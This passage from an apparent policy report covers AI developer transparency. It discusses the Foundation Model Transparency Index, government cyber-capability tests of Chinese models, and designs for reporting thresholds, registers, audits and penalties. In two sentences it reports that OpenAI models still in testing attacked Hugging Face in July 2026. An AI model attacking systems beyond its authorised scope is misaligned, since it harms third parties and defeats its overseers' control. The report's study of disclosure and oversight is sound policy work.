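These figures describe an equilibrium only if enough firms are silent because they know nothing. Otherwise the average silent firm is worth so little that every informed firm above A prefers to disclose, and Franke and Simons argue that the remaining silence then unravels. For ρ = 1, their condition simplifies to

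(16q²/3) × p/(1 − p) > A²/(1 − 2A).

With A = 0.4 the right-hand side is 0.8, so p must exceed about 0.19 when q is 0.8 and about 0.13 when q is 1. Franke and Simons use p = 0.1 in their illustrations, which would be too low here. The following table uses p = 0.2 and their formula for the level above which firms volunteer.

| Per 100 informed firms | q = 0.8 | q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply (the lowest values) | 15 | 20 |
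| Hide illegally | 25 | 20 |
| Stay silent legally | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Volunteer (the highest values) | 59.6 | 57.6 |
| Average mispricing, all firms | 0.069 | 0.065 |

Stronger enforcement makes five more firms comply and two fewer volunteer. Some of the worst firms now disclose, which raises the average value of the silent firms from about 0.40 to 0.42. A firm worth 0.41 used to gain by disclosing and now gains by staying silent. The volunteers therefore withdraw because the reputation of silent firms has improved, whereas the small German companies in the earlier study could rely on what readers learned from their rivals' accounts.

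The five firms that now comply are worth between 0.15 and 0.20, but investors had been paying about 0.40 for each one that escaped detection. The two that stop volunteering are overpriced by no more than 0.02. Mispricing, the average gap between a firm's price and its true value, therefore falls. Even allowing for the hidden firms that enforcers would have caught anyway, it would take about a dozen lost volunteers to offset the benefit of one newly compliant firm. Investors could receive fewer disclosures and still be better informed.

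Franke and Simons go further and conclude that stronger enforcement reduces the total number of disclosures. That conclusion appears to rest on an error. Their formula for the firms that remain silent after enforcement counts the width of the illegally silent firms' range of values twice. When this is corrected, total disclosure rises in this example. It can still fall in the model, but only slightly, and only when nearly every firm is informed.

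The prediction that the worst firms comply first assumes that those firms are the most likely to be caught and that their penalty grows with what they hide, but hospital fines depend on the number of beds. Suppose that every hiding firm has a 20% chance of being caught and paying a fixed fine of 0.40, while the price of silence stays at 0.40. A firm worth 0.35 can expect 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × (0.35 − 0.40) = 0.31 from hiding, so it complies. A firm worth 0.10 can expect 0.26, so it hides. Every firm worth less than 0.30 hides, so the missing reports are the worst ones, as in the example of the ten trials.

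Warnings without fines are even weaker. If a firm that is caught only has to publish what it should have published before, then ρ is zero and it loses nothing by hiding the information. Yet many hospitals posted their prices before CMS wrote to them, so reputation, habit or fear of a later fine must also matter.

It is easy to notice when a well-known AI developer publishes no framework, but much harder to notice when it publishes a long report that leaves out its worst test. Stronger enforcement of the duty to publish may therefore lead developers to hide information by leaving it out of their reports instead of not publishing, as with the blank cells in hospital files.

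## Scoring and testing AI developers that no rule binds

A developer can hide its worst test result by leaving it out of a long report, but only until someone else runs the same test. Outsiders can score every developer on what it publishes, which makes gaps easy to see, or test the models themselves. Neither method requires a law, so outsiders can use both on exempt and foreign developers.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

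Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores each developer and its flagship model on 100 questions, with one point for each satisfactory answer. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

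A developer earns one point, for example, if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results at release. It earns another if it publishes the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat those tests. It can also earn a point by admitting that it lacks certain information and naming the company that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much electricity a training run used.

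Wan and colleagues asked 23 developers to write reports answering the questions. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Their reports could include facts the companies had never published. The researchers also scored Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, using reports they compiled from websites, technical papers and regulatory filings with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The developers then saw their draft scores and could correct or add to their answers. These changes raised the average score by almost ten points.

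### Exempt developers at both ends of the ranking

The 13 developers averaged 41 out of 100, with scores from 14 to 95. The table sorts them by their likely position under California's SB 53. Mistral, as calculated earlier, is probably below the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. AI21 Labs is probably far below it, since it reported 6 × 10^23 operations for its 2024 model. IBM and Writer each put the total cost of their models at $10 million or less, whereas 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million if an hour on one chip costs $2 and the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (both rough assumptions).

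| Likely position under SB 53 | Scores | Average | Average on the five risk questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large frontier developers | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, xAI 14 | 33 | 32% |
| Below the compute threshold | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Mistral 18 | 63 | 50% |
| Unclear | Amazon 39, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Midjourney 14 | 28 | 15% |

The developers below the threshold scored almost twice as high as the large frontier developers, which shows that some exempt developers will publish a great deal without being required to. The scores don't measure what SB 53 achieved, because Wan and colleagues finished scoring before the law took effect.

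It is harder to say how many would do so. The three high scorers in the second row all volunteered to write reports. Ten of the 23 developers got no score, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere and Baidu, which declined, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which did not reply. The six developers that Wan and colleagues scored without a company report averaged 25. If the ten unscored developers also averaged 25, the overall average would fall from 41 to 34.

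Signatories of the European Code of Practice averaged 11 points more than non-signatories, but IBM accounts for most of that lead. Without IBM, the lead is four points.

The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and it seems to have fallen sharply in 2025. Much of the fall may come from changes to the questions, since only nine of the 100 stayed the same and many of the others became stricter. Fewer developers also took part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the developers contacted in 2024 wrote reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Mistral, for instance, wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score dropped from 55 to 18.

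Some developers did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and the size of its training data in 2024 but disclosed neither in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider.

### What developers publish of their own accord

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because a company that builds on a model takes on some of the model's risks. That would fit the idea that purchasing staff are harder to mislead than diners. But Amazon, which the index also counts as a business seller, scored only 39, and one company refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency didn't suit firms that sell to businesses.

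Openness with researchers doesn't guarantee compliance with the law. IBM earned every available point on training data, and Writer did better than most, yet the AI Accountability Lab's December 2026 list had no European training summary from either company.

Some developers publish their models but say little about how they made them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training data details that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as a Swiss public consortium that, according to Mozilla, released its data and training code along with its model. In the index, Alibaba and DeepSeek each earned three of the four points for basic information about their models. On the five risk questions, DeepSeek earned one point and Alibaba none, and neither earned any for monitoring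 its model after release.

These scores may be slightly unfair to the Chinese companies. A Chinese speaker searched for their documents, but all the researchers work in the United States. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may assume Western institutions. For example, a Chinese developer might coordinate with its government in a way the index doesn't count.

There is less doubt about safety frameworks. METR's December 2025 count included several companies that may be exempt from SB 53, but it did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba. The closest Chinese equivalent is probably the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and set capability thresholds in advance, which is close to the core of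 a frontier AI framework. However, it states that it does not represent the position of any institution, so nobody can hold Alibaba to its recommendations.

### Tests that need no cooperation

Governments can test a developer's released models even if it publishes no risk assessment. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have both tested Chinese models whose developers California could hardly force to report.

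CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. Digital Today reports that the test used nine benchmarks in five areas. DeepSeek had described the model as roughly equal to the American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. An earlier CAISI evaluation, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also examined security and censorship and found problems with both.

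An American agency has an interest in finding that Chinese models are behind, and The Decoder points out that CAISI's claim of a widening gap conflicts with an independent index, which shows a fairly steady one. But DeepSeek had an interest in the opposite result, and its own figures are open to error because developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on the questions in a public benchmark. None of the 13 developers in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Private tests like those CAISI ran are harder to prepare for.

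UK AISI compared open-weight models with leading American ones on cyberattack skills in July 2026. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* explains that the tests included both single tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, and longer attacks that a model had to carry out alone. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, came close to American models released a few months earlier. UK AISI put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's figure of eight months comes from testing a different model on a much wider range of skills, so the two estimates don't conflict.

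The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a benchmark built from 41 known software flaws, it scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. That is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to about 45%, so it mainly shows that the model can complete the attack at all. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of this work.

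The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The scores therefore compare capabilities, and a reader can't conclude from them that the American models are more dangerous in the form customers receive. A reader also can't check the comparison against other results for the same models, because the American models were unnamed (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

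These tests still make a developer's silence matter less. Suppose a government institute has tested model B, an open-weight model whose developer publishes nothing. The insurer choosing between A and B no longer has to guess whether B's developer ran a test and disliked the result. A developer that expects such a test also gains little by hiding what the test will show.

### What a released model cannot reveal

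The transparency index roughly measures how much outsiders can find out for themselves. For 59% of the questions about what went into a model, such as data and computing, only developers that had written their own reports earned the point. The figure was 17% for questions about the model itself and 22% for questions about its use. Developers that agree to write reports are more open anyway, which partly explains these results, but not why the figure is so much higher for data and computing.

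| What a reader wants to know | What outsiders can learn from a released model |
| --- | --- |
| What the model can do | A good deal, though better prompts or further training may bring out more |
| Whether it refuses harmful requests | Its default behaviour, which others can change if they have the weights |
| What data the developer used | Very little |
| What incidents have occurred | Nothing, unless a victim or witness reports them |
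| How the developer uses the model internally | Nothing |
| What unreleased models can do | Nothing |

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so examining OpenAI's released models would not have revealed the attack.

For open-weight models, some of this information may not exist anywhere. A developer can see how customers use a model on its own servers, but not what people do with copies on their own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

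Closed models from exempt developers pose another problem, because the developer controls the tester's access. It can close the tester's account or change the model after the test. Only five of the 13 developers in the index disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a legal safe harbour to protect outside evaluators who test a model in good faith. Such a law would help most with small closed models, which attract less attention from governments.

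### A high score is not a safety rating

A transparency index rewards candour, but a candid developer may still be careless. IBM published its model's results for seven kinds of harm, with scores from 0.81 to 0.87 on a scale where higher is better. It would have earned the same point for results half as good. The total score also gives little weight to safety. A model's risks and built-in safeguards account for ten of the 100 points, so a developer could score 90 while disclosing nothing about either.

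This is a good reason not to choose a model by its total score, but a weaker reason to ignore the index, because readers can look at the risk answers separately and judge the published results. IBM was also the only developer that published what outsiders need to repeat its risk tests. Publishing the same information would make a developer with bad safeguards easier to criticise than one that scores zero.

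Other scorecards try to grade conduct directly. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, whose evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. These grades depend more on the graders' opinions about which practices matter. They also depend on disclosure, because graders can notice a weakened commitment only if the company published the original. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review by Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, of how 13 developers document the effects of their models after release, including whether they report incidents.

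### Results that arrive after release

Another weakness of outside tests is that they usually begin once a model is available. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Network defenders therefore had about four days' warning before the date by which anyone would be able to download the model, and only because Moonshot offered access to it before publishing the weights.

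The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes in *Red Lines* (2026) that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of any major release. That would help defenders, but a three-day test will probably rely on standard benchmarks and could miss the unusual behaviour that worries the House committee. Testers could do better with access before release, but exempt developers have no duty to provide it.

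How much a delay matters depends on who uses the result. An insurer that buys a model in September can use a test from July. Defenders need the result sooner. For an open-weight model, even a prompt result may come too late to prevent harm, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

Index compilers and government testers also have to choose which models to examine, and they favour prominent ones. Wan and colleagues selected companies for their influence, and the two institutes chose DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, among the strongest Chinese models of their time. A hospital considering a diagnostic model from a small exempt developer will probably find no score and no government test. If it has the staff, it can test the model itself before buying, but it will still depend on the developer to learn about past incidents.

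## How reports from frontier developers could be designed

Outside testers cannot learn about a developer's past incidents, its internal use of AI or its unreleased models, so the public depends on the developer to report them. Legislators who want such reports must decide who owes one, what goes into it, how readers will know when one is missing, and how anyone can check it. Ziosi and colleagues treat some of these choices as still open in California, including which companies the law should cover. Some possible answers are already law somewhere, others are published proposals, and the rest are inferences from how firms behaved under other disclosure rules.

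### Who should report

This section uses three imaginary developers to compare the options. Oak is a large American company. Sapling is an American laboratory with 150 staff and a closed model nearly as capable as Oak's. Banyan is a foreign company that publishes its model's weights.

| | Oak | Sapling | Banyan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training run (operations) | 5 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
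| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $40 million | $300 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $15 billion | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
| Score on a government cyberattack test | 75% | 70% | 45% |
| Monthly users | 300 million (60 million in the EU) | 50,000 | 2 million, plus anyone with a copy |

Whether the rule covers them depends on the trigger, meaning the fact about a developer that brings the duty into force.

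| Trigger | Status | Oak | Sapling | Banyan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10^26 training operations | Law in California | In | Out | Out |
| Over 10^25 training operations | Law in the EU, for systemic risk | In | In | In |
| Revenue over $500 million | Law in California, but only alongside the compute line | In | Out | Out |
| AI research spending over $1 billion | Published proposal | In | In | Out |
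| Test score over 40% | Published proposal in general form; the 40% is invented | In | In | In |
| Over 30,000 monthly users | Bill introduced in Congress in 2023 | In | In | In |
| At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | EU law for online platforms | In | Out | Out |

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes the best case for a compute trigger. Among models of the same type, more training compute correlates with greater capability. Compute is also fairly easy to define and measure, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could roughly predict what a large training run would produce and prepare for it.

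Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that compute will stay easy to define. Suppose Sapling's figure leaves out 1.5 × 10^25 operations on a run that failed partway and 2 × 10^25 on generating artificial training text. Including both brings the total to 1.15 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold. A model can also give better answers by using more compute on each question after training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold rules it reviews attaches a duty to this use of compute.

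A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold set at today's frontier would, in two years, cover models trained with one sixteenth of the compute used for the most advanced ones. Raising the European threshold to 10^26, a proposal the paper describes, would exempt both Sapling and Banyan.

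Rules could also set lower compute thresholds for specialised models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set its general threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Such thresholds partly answer Governor Newsom's objection that small specialised models can be dangerous, but only for dangers that somebody has foreseen.

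Revenue is easier to check than compute, and a company can't reduce it without giving up income. But revenue measures how well a developer can bear the cost of reporting, and it is a poor guide to how dangerous the developer's models are. Sapling, for example, earns almost nothing but has a model nearly as capable as Oak's.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because the trigger concerns the company and not a particular model, developers could report at regular intervals instead of only when they release a model. The reports could describe new capabilities and dangerous behaviour in any model the developer was training, storing or using. Such a duty could have covered the OpenAI models that attacked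 Hugging Face during testing.

Private companies rarely publish their research spending, so a regulator would need access to their financial records. A developer might also split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. But on Banyan, they admit they "do not have any very good answer" if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier.

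A capability trigger addresses that gap. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that American policymakers worried about what models could do but set thresholds based on what went into them. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. European law already goes partway. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, and that the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not one.

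Developers do most of the testing, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a bad result brings regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. A government institute could run the deciding test itself, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. That would work for Banyan, whose weights anyone can download, but Sapling could refuse access until release.

User numbers measure how many people depend on a model, which matters for everyday failures such as bad medical advice. They are a poor guide to misuse, because an attacker needs only one account. They also undercount the users of open-weight models, since Banyan cannot see who runs copies of its model.

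A broad trigger seems sensible for a duty that costs little to meet, and a narrower one for a duty that costs more. Every developer whose general-purpose model has more than 30,000 monthly users, or took more than 10^25 operations to train, could owe a short report. A developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, or whose model scores above a set level on a government test, could owe a longer one. Oak, Sapling and Banyan would then all owe both. This combination is an inference, and it would leave some developers unsure whether they will owe the longer report. Sapling can predict its spending, but Banyan can't be sure how its model will score, so Banyan would need some time to comply after the test.

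Somebody must also be able to change the thresholds. The European Commission can amend its compute threshold without new legislation, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that a federal law must give an agency this power because Congress can take years to amend a statute. But an agency can also use this power to narrow a rule, as the EPA did with its pollution reports in 2006.

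### A short report and a longer one

Social media companies tried transparency reports before AI developers did. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) report in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* that 6 technology companies published them in 2012 and 88 by 2021. Each company chose what to count and how, so readers could rarely compare the reports. European rules then specified some of the figures companies had to report. In the first reports under those rules, X listed over 2,000 content moderators for English and at most two for each of several other languages, including Dutch and Polish.

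Bommasani and Klyman's team drew six principles from this history. The reports should be in one place, with a fixed structure and enough context to understand them. Someone other than the developer should decide what they cover. All developers should use the same fields and explain how they calculated each figure. If a developer withholds an answer, it should leave the field visible and, where possible, say why.

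Their proposal had 100 fields, which is a lot for a small developer to fill in or for a hospital to read. Bommasani and Klyman later joined Shen and colleagues in arguing that a disclosure rule should have a clear aim, because a rule with too many aims may confuse people. They also warn against requiring statements that nobody can verify, unless the law creates a way to do so. They were writing about training data, but the same reasoning favours a short list of safety disclosures.

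Internal use needs more attention than it got in 2024, because developers now rely on their own models to build the next ones. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want reports on any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. They would give priority to four items:

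- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and how it would respond
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The following division into two reports is an inference that draws on these proposals and on existing law.

| Subject | Short report | Added in the longer report | What is already law or proposed |
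| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Developer, model, release date, range of training compute | Range of research spending | California requires the basic details, but not compute or spending |
| Dangerous capabilities | For each listed risk, a standard result or "not tested" | Every test named in the developer's framework | California requires summaries from large developers |
| Safeguards | What they block, and whether users can remove them | How often outside testers got past them | Bommasani and colleagues propose reporting on safeguards |
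| Incidents | Number of serious incidents, or "not monitored" | Number per million hours of monitored use | California requires confidential incident reports |
| Internal use | Nothing | The four items above, every 90 days | Charnock and colleagues' proposal |
| Commitments | Nothing | Frontier AI framework and any changes | Law in California for large developers |

The option to answer "not tested" may be the most valuable part of the short report. A developer that ran no tests can comply by writing just that. If developers with nothing to disclose have to say so, and a false answer carries a penalty, it becomes much harder for those with bad results to hide them by staying silent.

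Many developers that expect a bad result could also answer "not tested." Buyers can refuse to accept that answer, and governments can test the model themselves, but the law would probably have to require the largest developers to run the test, which goes beyond disclosure.

Incident counts need a denominator, such as hours of monitored use, because raw counts make developers that monitor more look worse. If Oak finds 80 incidents in 4 million hours of monitored use, its rate is 20 per million hours. If Sapling finds 5 in 50,000 hours, its rate is 100 per million, five times Oak's despite the lower count. Poor monitoring lowers the rate by missing incidents, so readers also need to know what each developer's monitoring can detect.

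Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure about internal use could do harm. If Oak announces that it has moved much of its computing to internal research, its rivals may speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues would have developers give detailed figures of that kind to regulators or trusted outsiders instead of publishing them. They also accept that pressure to publish may discourage a developer from examining its own practices closely.

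### A test result that readers can compare

A benchmark score means little unless readers know how the test was run. Bommasani and colleagues cite Google's comparison of its Gemini model with GPT-4 on a general knowledge benchmark. Gemini's prompt included 32 worked examples and encouraged step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4's was an ordinary prompt with five examples.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and testers count any success in five independent attempts, it passes with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Two developers could therefore accurately report 30% and 83% for the same model.

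A standard field for a biological-risk test might look like this, with an invented test and result.

| Entry | Oak's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Test and version | Laboratory Troubleshooting Test, version 2.1, 200 unpublished questions |
| Model tested | The released version, three weeks before release |
| Conditions | Safeguards off, web search on, one attempt per question |
| Result | 124 correct answers (62%) |
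| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 55% to 69% |
| Human comparison | Specialists averaged 45% in the same conditions |
| Evaluator | An outside laboratory, which Oak paid |
| Earlier runs of this test | Two, with scores of 58% and 61% |
| Withheld | The questions, which the regulator holds |

The interval comes from the usual approximation for a proportion,

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200) ≈ 0.62 ± 0.07.

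If Sapling scores 57% on the same version, that would not be enough to show that its model is safer. If the two models' errors are independent, the margin on the difference between their scores is about 10 points, twice the difference itself. The test would need roughly 740 questions to separate the two scores. Without the uncertainty line on the form, readers might rank the developers by differences that could be due to chance.

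Requiring developers to report earlier runs makes it harder for them to repeat a test until they get a score they like. Including the test's version number lets testers replace questions that have leaked or become too easy without misleading anyone who compares results over time. Charnock and colleagues note that the best models may already score near the maximum on two benchmarks they recommend for tracking automated AI research.

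A more serious drawback of standard tests is that developers will prepare for them, and dangers the tests don't measure may get less attention. Letting developers also report results from their own tests would help, though readers couldn't compare those across developers.

### A register that explains each gap

Readers also need to know why a report is missing. A public register could show this by giving every known developer one of five marks. In the sample below, Larch and Rowan are small developers that fall below both thresholds for the short report.

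| Developer | Mark | Reason shown | What a reader can infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak | Filed | Both reports arrived on time | Nothing from the mark itself; the results and blank fields matter |
| Sapling | Late | Longer report 30 days overdue | Probably bad news or poor organisation, and more worrying each month |
| Larch | Exempt | Fewer than 30,000 users, small training run | Little; it may have run no tests, or disliked the results |
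| Rowan | Exempt, filed voluntarily | Below both lines | Its results, though developers with good results are likelier to volunteer |
| Banyan | Unknown | Has not told the regulator its compute or user numbers | Either of the above; the refusal to answer is a mild warning |

The marks can help readers infer a developer's test results. Suppose half of all developers have bad results. Among developers bound by the rule, 10% of those with good results and 40% of those with bad results miss the deadline. A "late" mark then raises the chance that a developer has bad results from 50% to 40/(40 + 10), or 80%.

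Suppose also that exempt developers never file, whatever their results, so an "exempt" mark leaves the chance of bad results at 50%. If an "unknown" developer is equally likely to be bound or exempt, it will be silent 70% of the time if its results are bad (the average of 100% if exempt and 40% if bound) and 55% of the time if they are good. Its silence raises the chance of bad results to only 70/(70 + 55), or 56%. A non-compliant developer therefore gains a good deal by keeping its status unclear.

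New York's law comes closest to creating such a register, but its public list will name only the large developers that file. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments put all reports in one database, and Shen and colleagues recommend a common website. The idea of marking developers as late, exempt or unknown is an inference from the clinical trial tracker, which works because outsiders know which results are due.

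To apply the marks, the regulator would need the power to ask developers about their compute, spending and users. It will sometimes make mistakes, and a wrong "late" mark could drive away a developer's customers. The regulator could reduce that risk by giving the developer two weeks to respond before the mark appears. A hurried buyer may also read "exempt" as approval, so "not required to report" would be better.

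As in clinical trials, a developer in the longer tier could also list the safety tests it plans before running them, and the register could later show how many it had reported. A reader who sees "10 planned, 7 reported" would know to ask about the other three. This should apply only to the tests named in developers' frameworks, because developers also run many informal checks that nobody could sensibly list. The proposal is an inference from clinical trials, and nobody has tried it with AI developers.

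### Reaching developers that the law does not bind

Exempt developers could file the short report voluntarily. There is a precedent, since *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) described the developer reports it released as rudimentary transparency reports. But a developer might file after a good result and stop after a bad one, so volunteers could agree to keep filing for two years and to face the same penalties for false statements as developers that are required to file. Some developers will refuse these terms, but buyers will have more reason to trust those that accept.

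Cloud companies and model-hosting sites could help when developers don't report. Bommasani and colleagues propose publishing a model's report wherever people can get the model, as well as on the developer's website. Legislators could require hosts to display the model's entry in the register. A customer who opens Banyan's model on an American cloud service would then see "unknown" even if Banyan ignored every letter. Hosts may drop obscure models to save trouble, and people can still download weights elsewhere.

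Hosts can also help to check training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the 2023 executive order required reports from companies hosting clusters that had very fast networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that limit would take about 12 days at full speed to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and about a month at 40% of full speed. A host would therefore know which customers could have crossed the threshold. It would not know what they had trained, and it would have no information about developers that use their own data centres. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers may also spread training across scattered hardware to avoid registration and monitoring.

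Government buyers have a simpler tool. A health ministry can refuse to buy any model that comes without a short report, regardless of the developer's size or location. This requires a line in a contract, not a new regulator, and the insurer choosing between models A and B could use the same line. But the ministry can't make a developer report if the developer doesn't want its business, and a strict rule might prevent the ministry from buying a cheap specialised model that would have served patients well.

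A developer regulated by several governments could use one report to comply with more than one law. CSIS finds that American state bills share core priorities with international approaches, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. Incident deadlines are a good place to start. Charnock and colleagues report that Europe's Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and New York allows 72 hours. One initial notice sent within 24 hours would meet those deadlines and California's deadline for emergencies.

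One risk of recognition is that developers would prefer to file wherever officials ask the fewest questions. Governments could limit this risk by accepting one another's forms while keeping their own powers to investigate and fine. They could also use the same form but set different thresholds for who must file. If Sapling were exempt in California but bound in Europe, Californians could still read its European report.

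### Audits, penalties and redactions

ARI complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether a company keeps its commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Audits would help, but evidence from company financial reporting suggests that compulsory audits discourage new firms. That is a reason to audit only the developers that file the longer reports and to check a random sample of the short ones.

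Outside reviewers can examine a developer's internal systems if the developer lets them. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in 2026 for a joint risk assessment. But all four agreed to this, and the developer most in need of an audit may refuse. An audit can also confirm that a developer fully complies with a weak framework. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

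Random checks work only if someone keeps doing them. Shen and colleagues recount that American regulators sampled food labels in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two responsible agencies later stopped random sampling.

The number of checks affects how large the fine must be. Suppose Oak files four reports a year, each with 20 test results, one of which is false. If the regulator reruns one randomly chosen test from each report, its chance of catching Oak during the year is 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%. If it reruns three from each report, the chance is 1 − 0.85^4, or 48%.

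In Franke and Simons' model, a penalty deters hiding only if it exceeds (1/φ − 1) times the firm's gain from hiding, where φ is the chance of being caught. That multiple is 4.4 with one check per report and 1.1 with three. If a false result brings Oak $50 million in sales, the fine has to exceed about $220 million with one check and $55 million with three.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If each report is checked once, a single fine of $1 million deters only lies worth less than about $230,000 to the developer. Europe's maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $600 million for Oak. Shen and colleagues recommend penalties proportional to a violation's scope and scale, and a single agency with clear responsibility and enough staff. The penalty for not filing should be at least as high as the penalty for a false report, or developers with bad news will not file.

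Honest reports can also be costly, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. A law could reduce the fine for problems that a developer reports before anyone else finds them. Critics could fairly say that this lowers fines for careless developers, so the reduction should not apply to a developer that reports the same failure year after year without fixing it.

Some information should stay out of public reports. An exact biological-risk score can help an attacker choose a model, especially an open-weight one whose safeguards anyone can try to remove. Developers could publish a range, such as "above specialist level", and give the exact score to the regulator. Readers would find it harder to compare models, but an insurer would still know there was a problem. SB 53 already lets large developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redaction.

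Charnock and colleagues propose a similar split, with a public summary and a fuller confidential version for regulators or trusted evaluators. They would also let a developer delay publishing commercially sensitive details about how its internal and public models are related. Legislators could go further and make every redaction expire after a year unless the developer justifies it again.

Two limits on redaction seem necessary, though both are inferences. Developers should never be able to redact whether they ran a test, and they should not be able to redact anything because it is embarrassing. If Oak could file every bad result confidentially, its public report would contain only good ones, and a hospital reading it would be no better informed than a doctor who sees only seven of ten trials.
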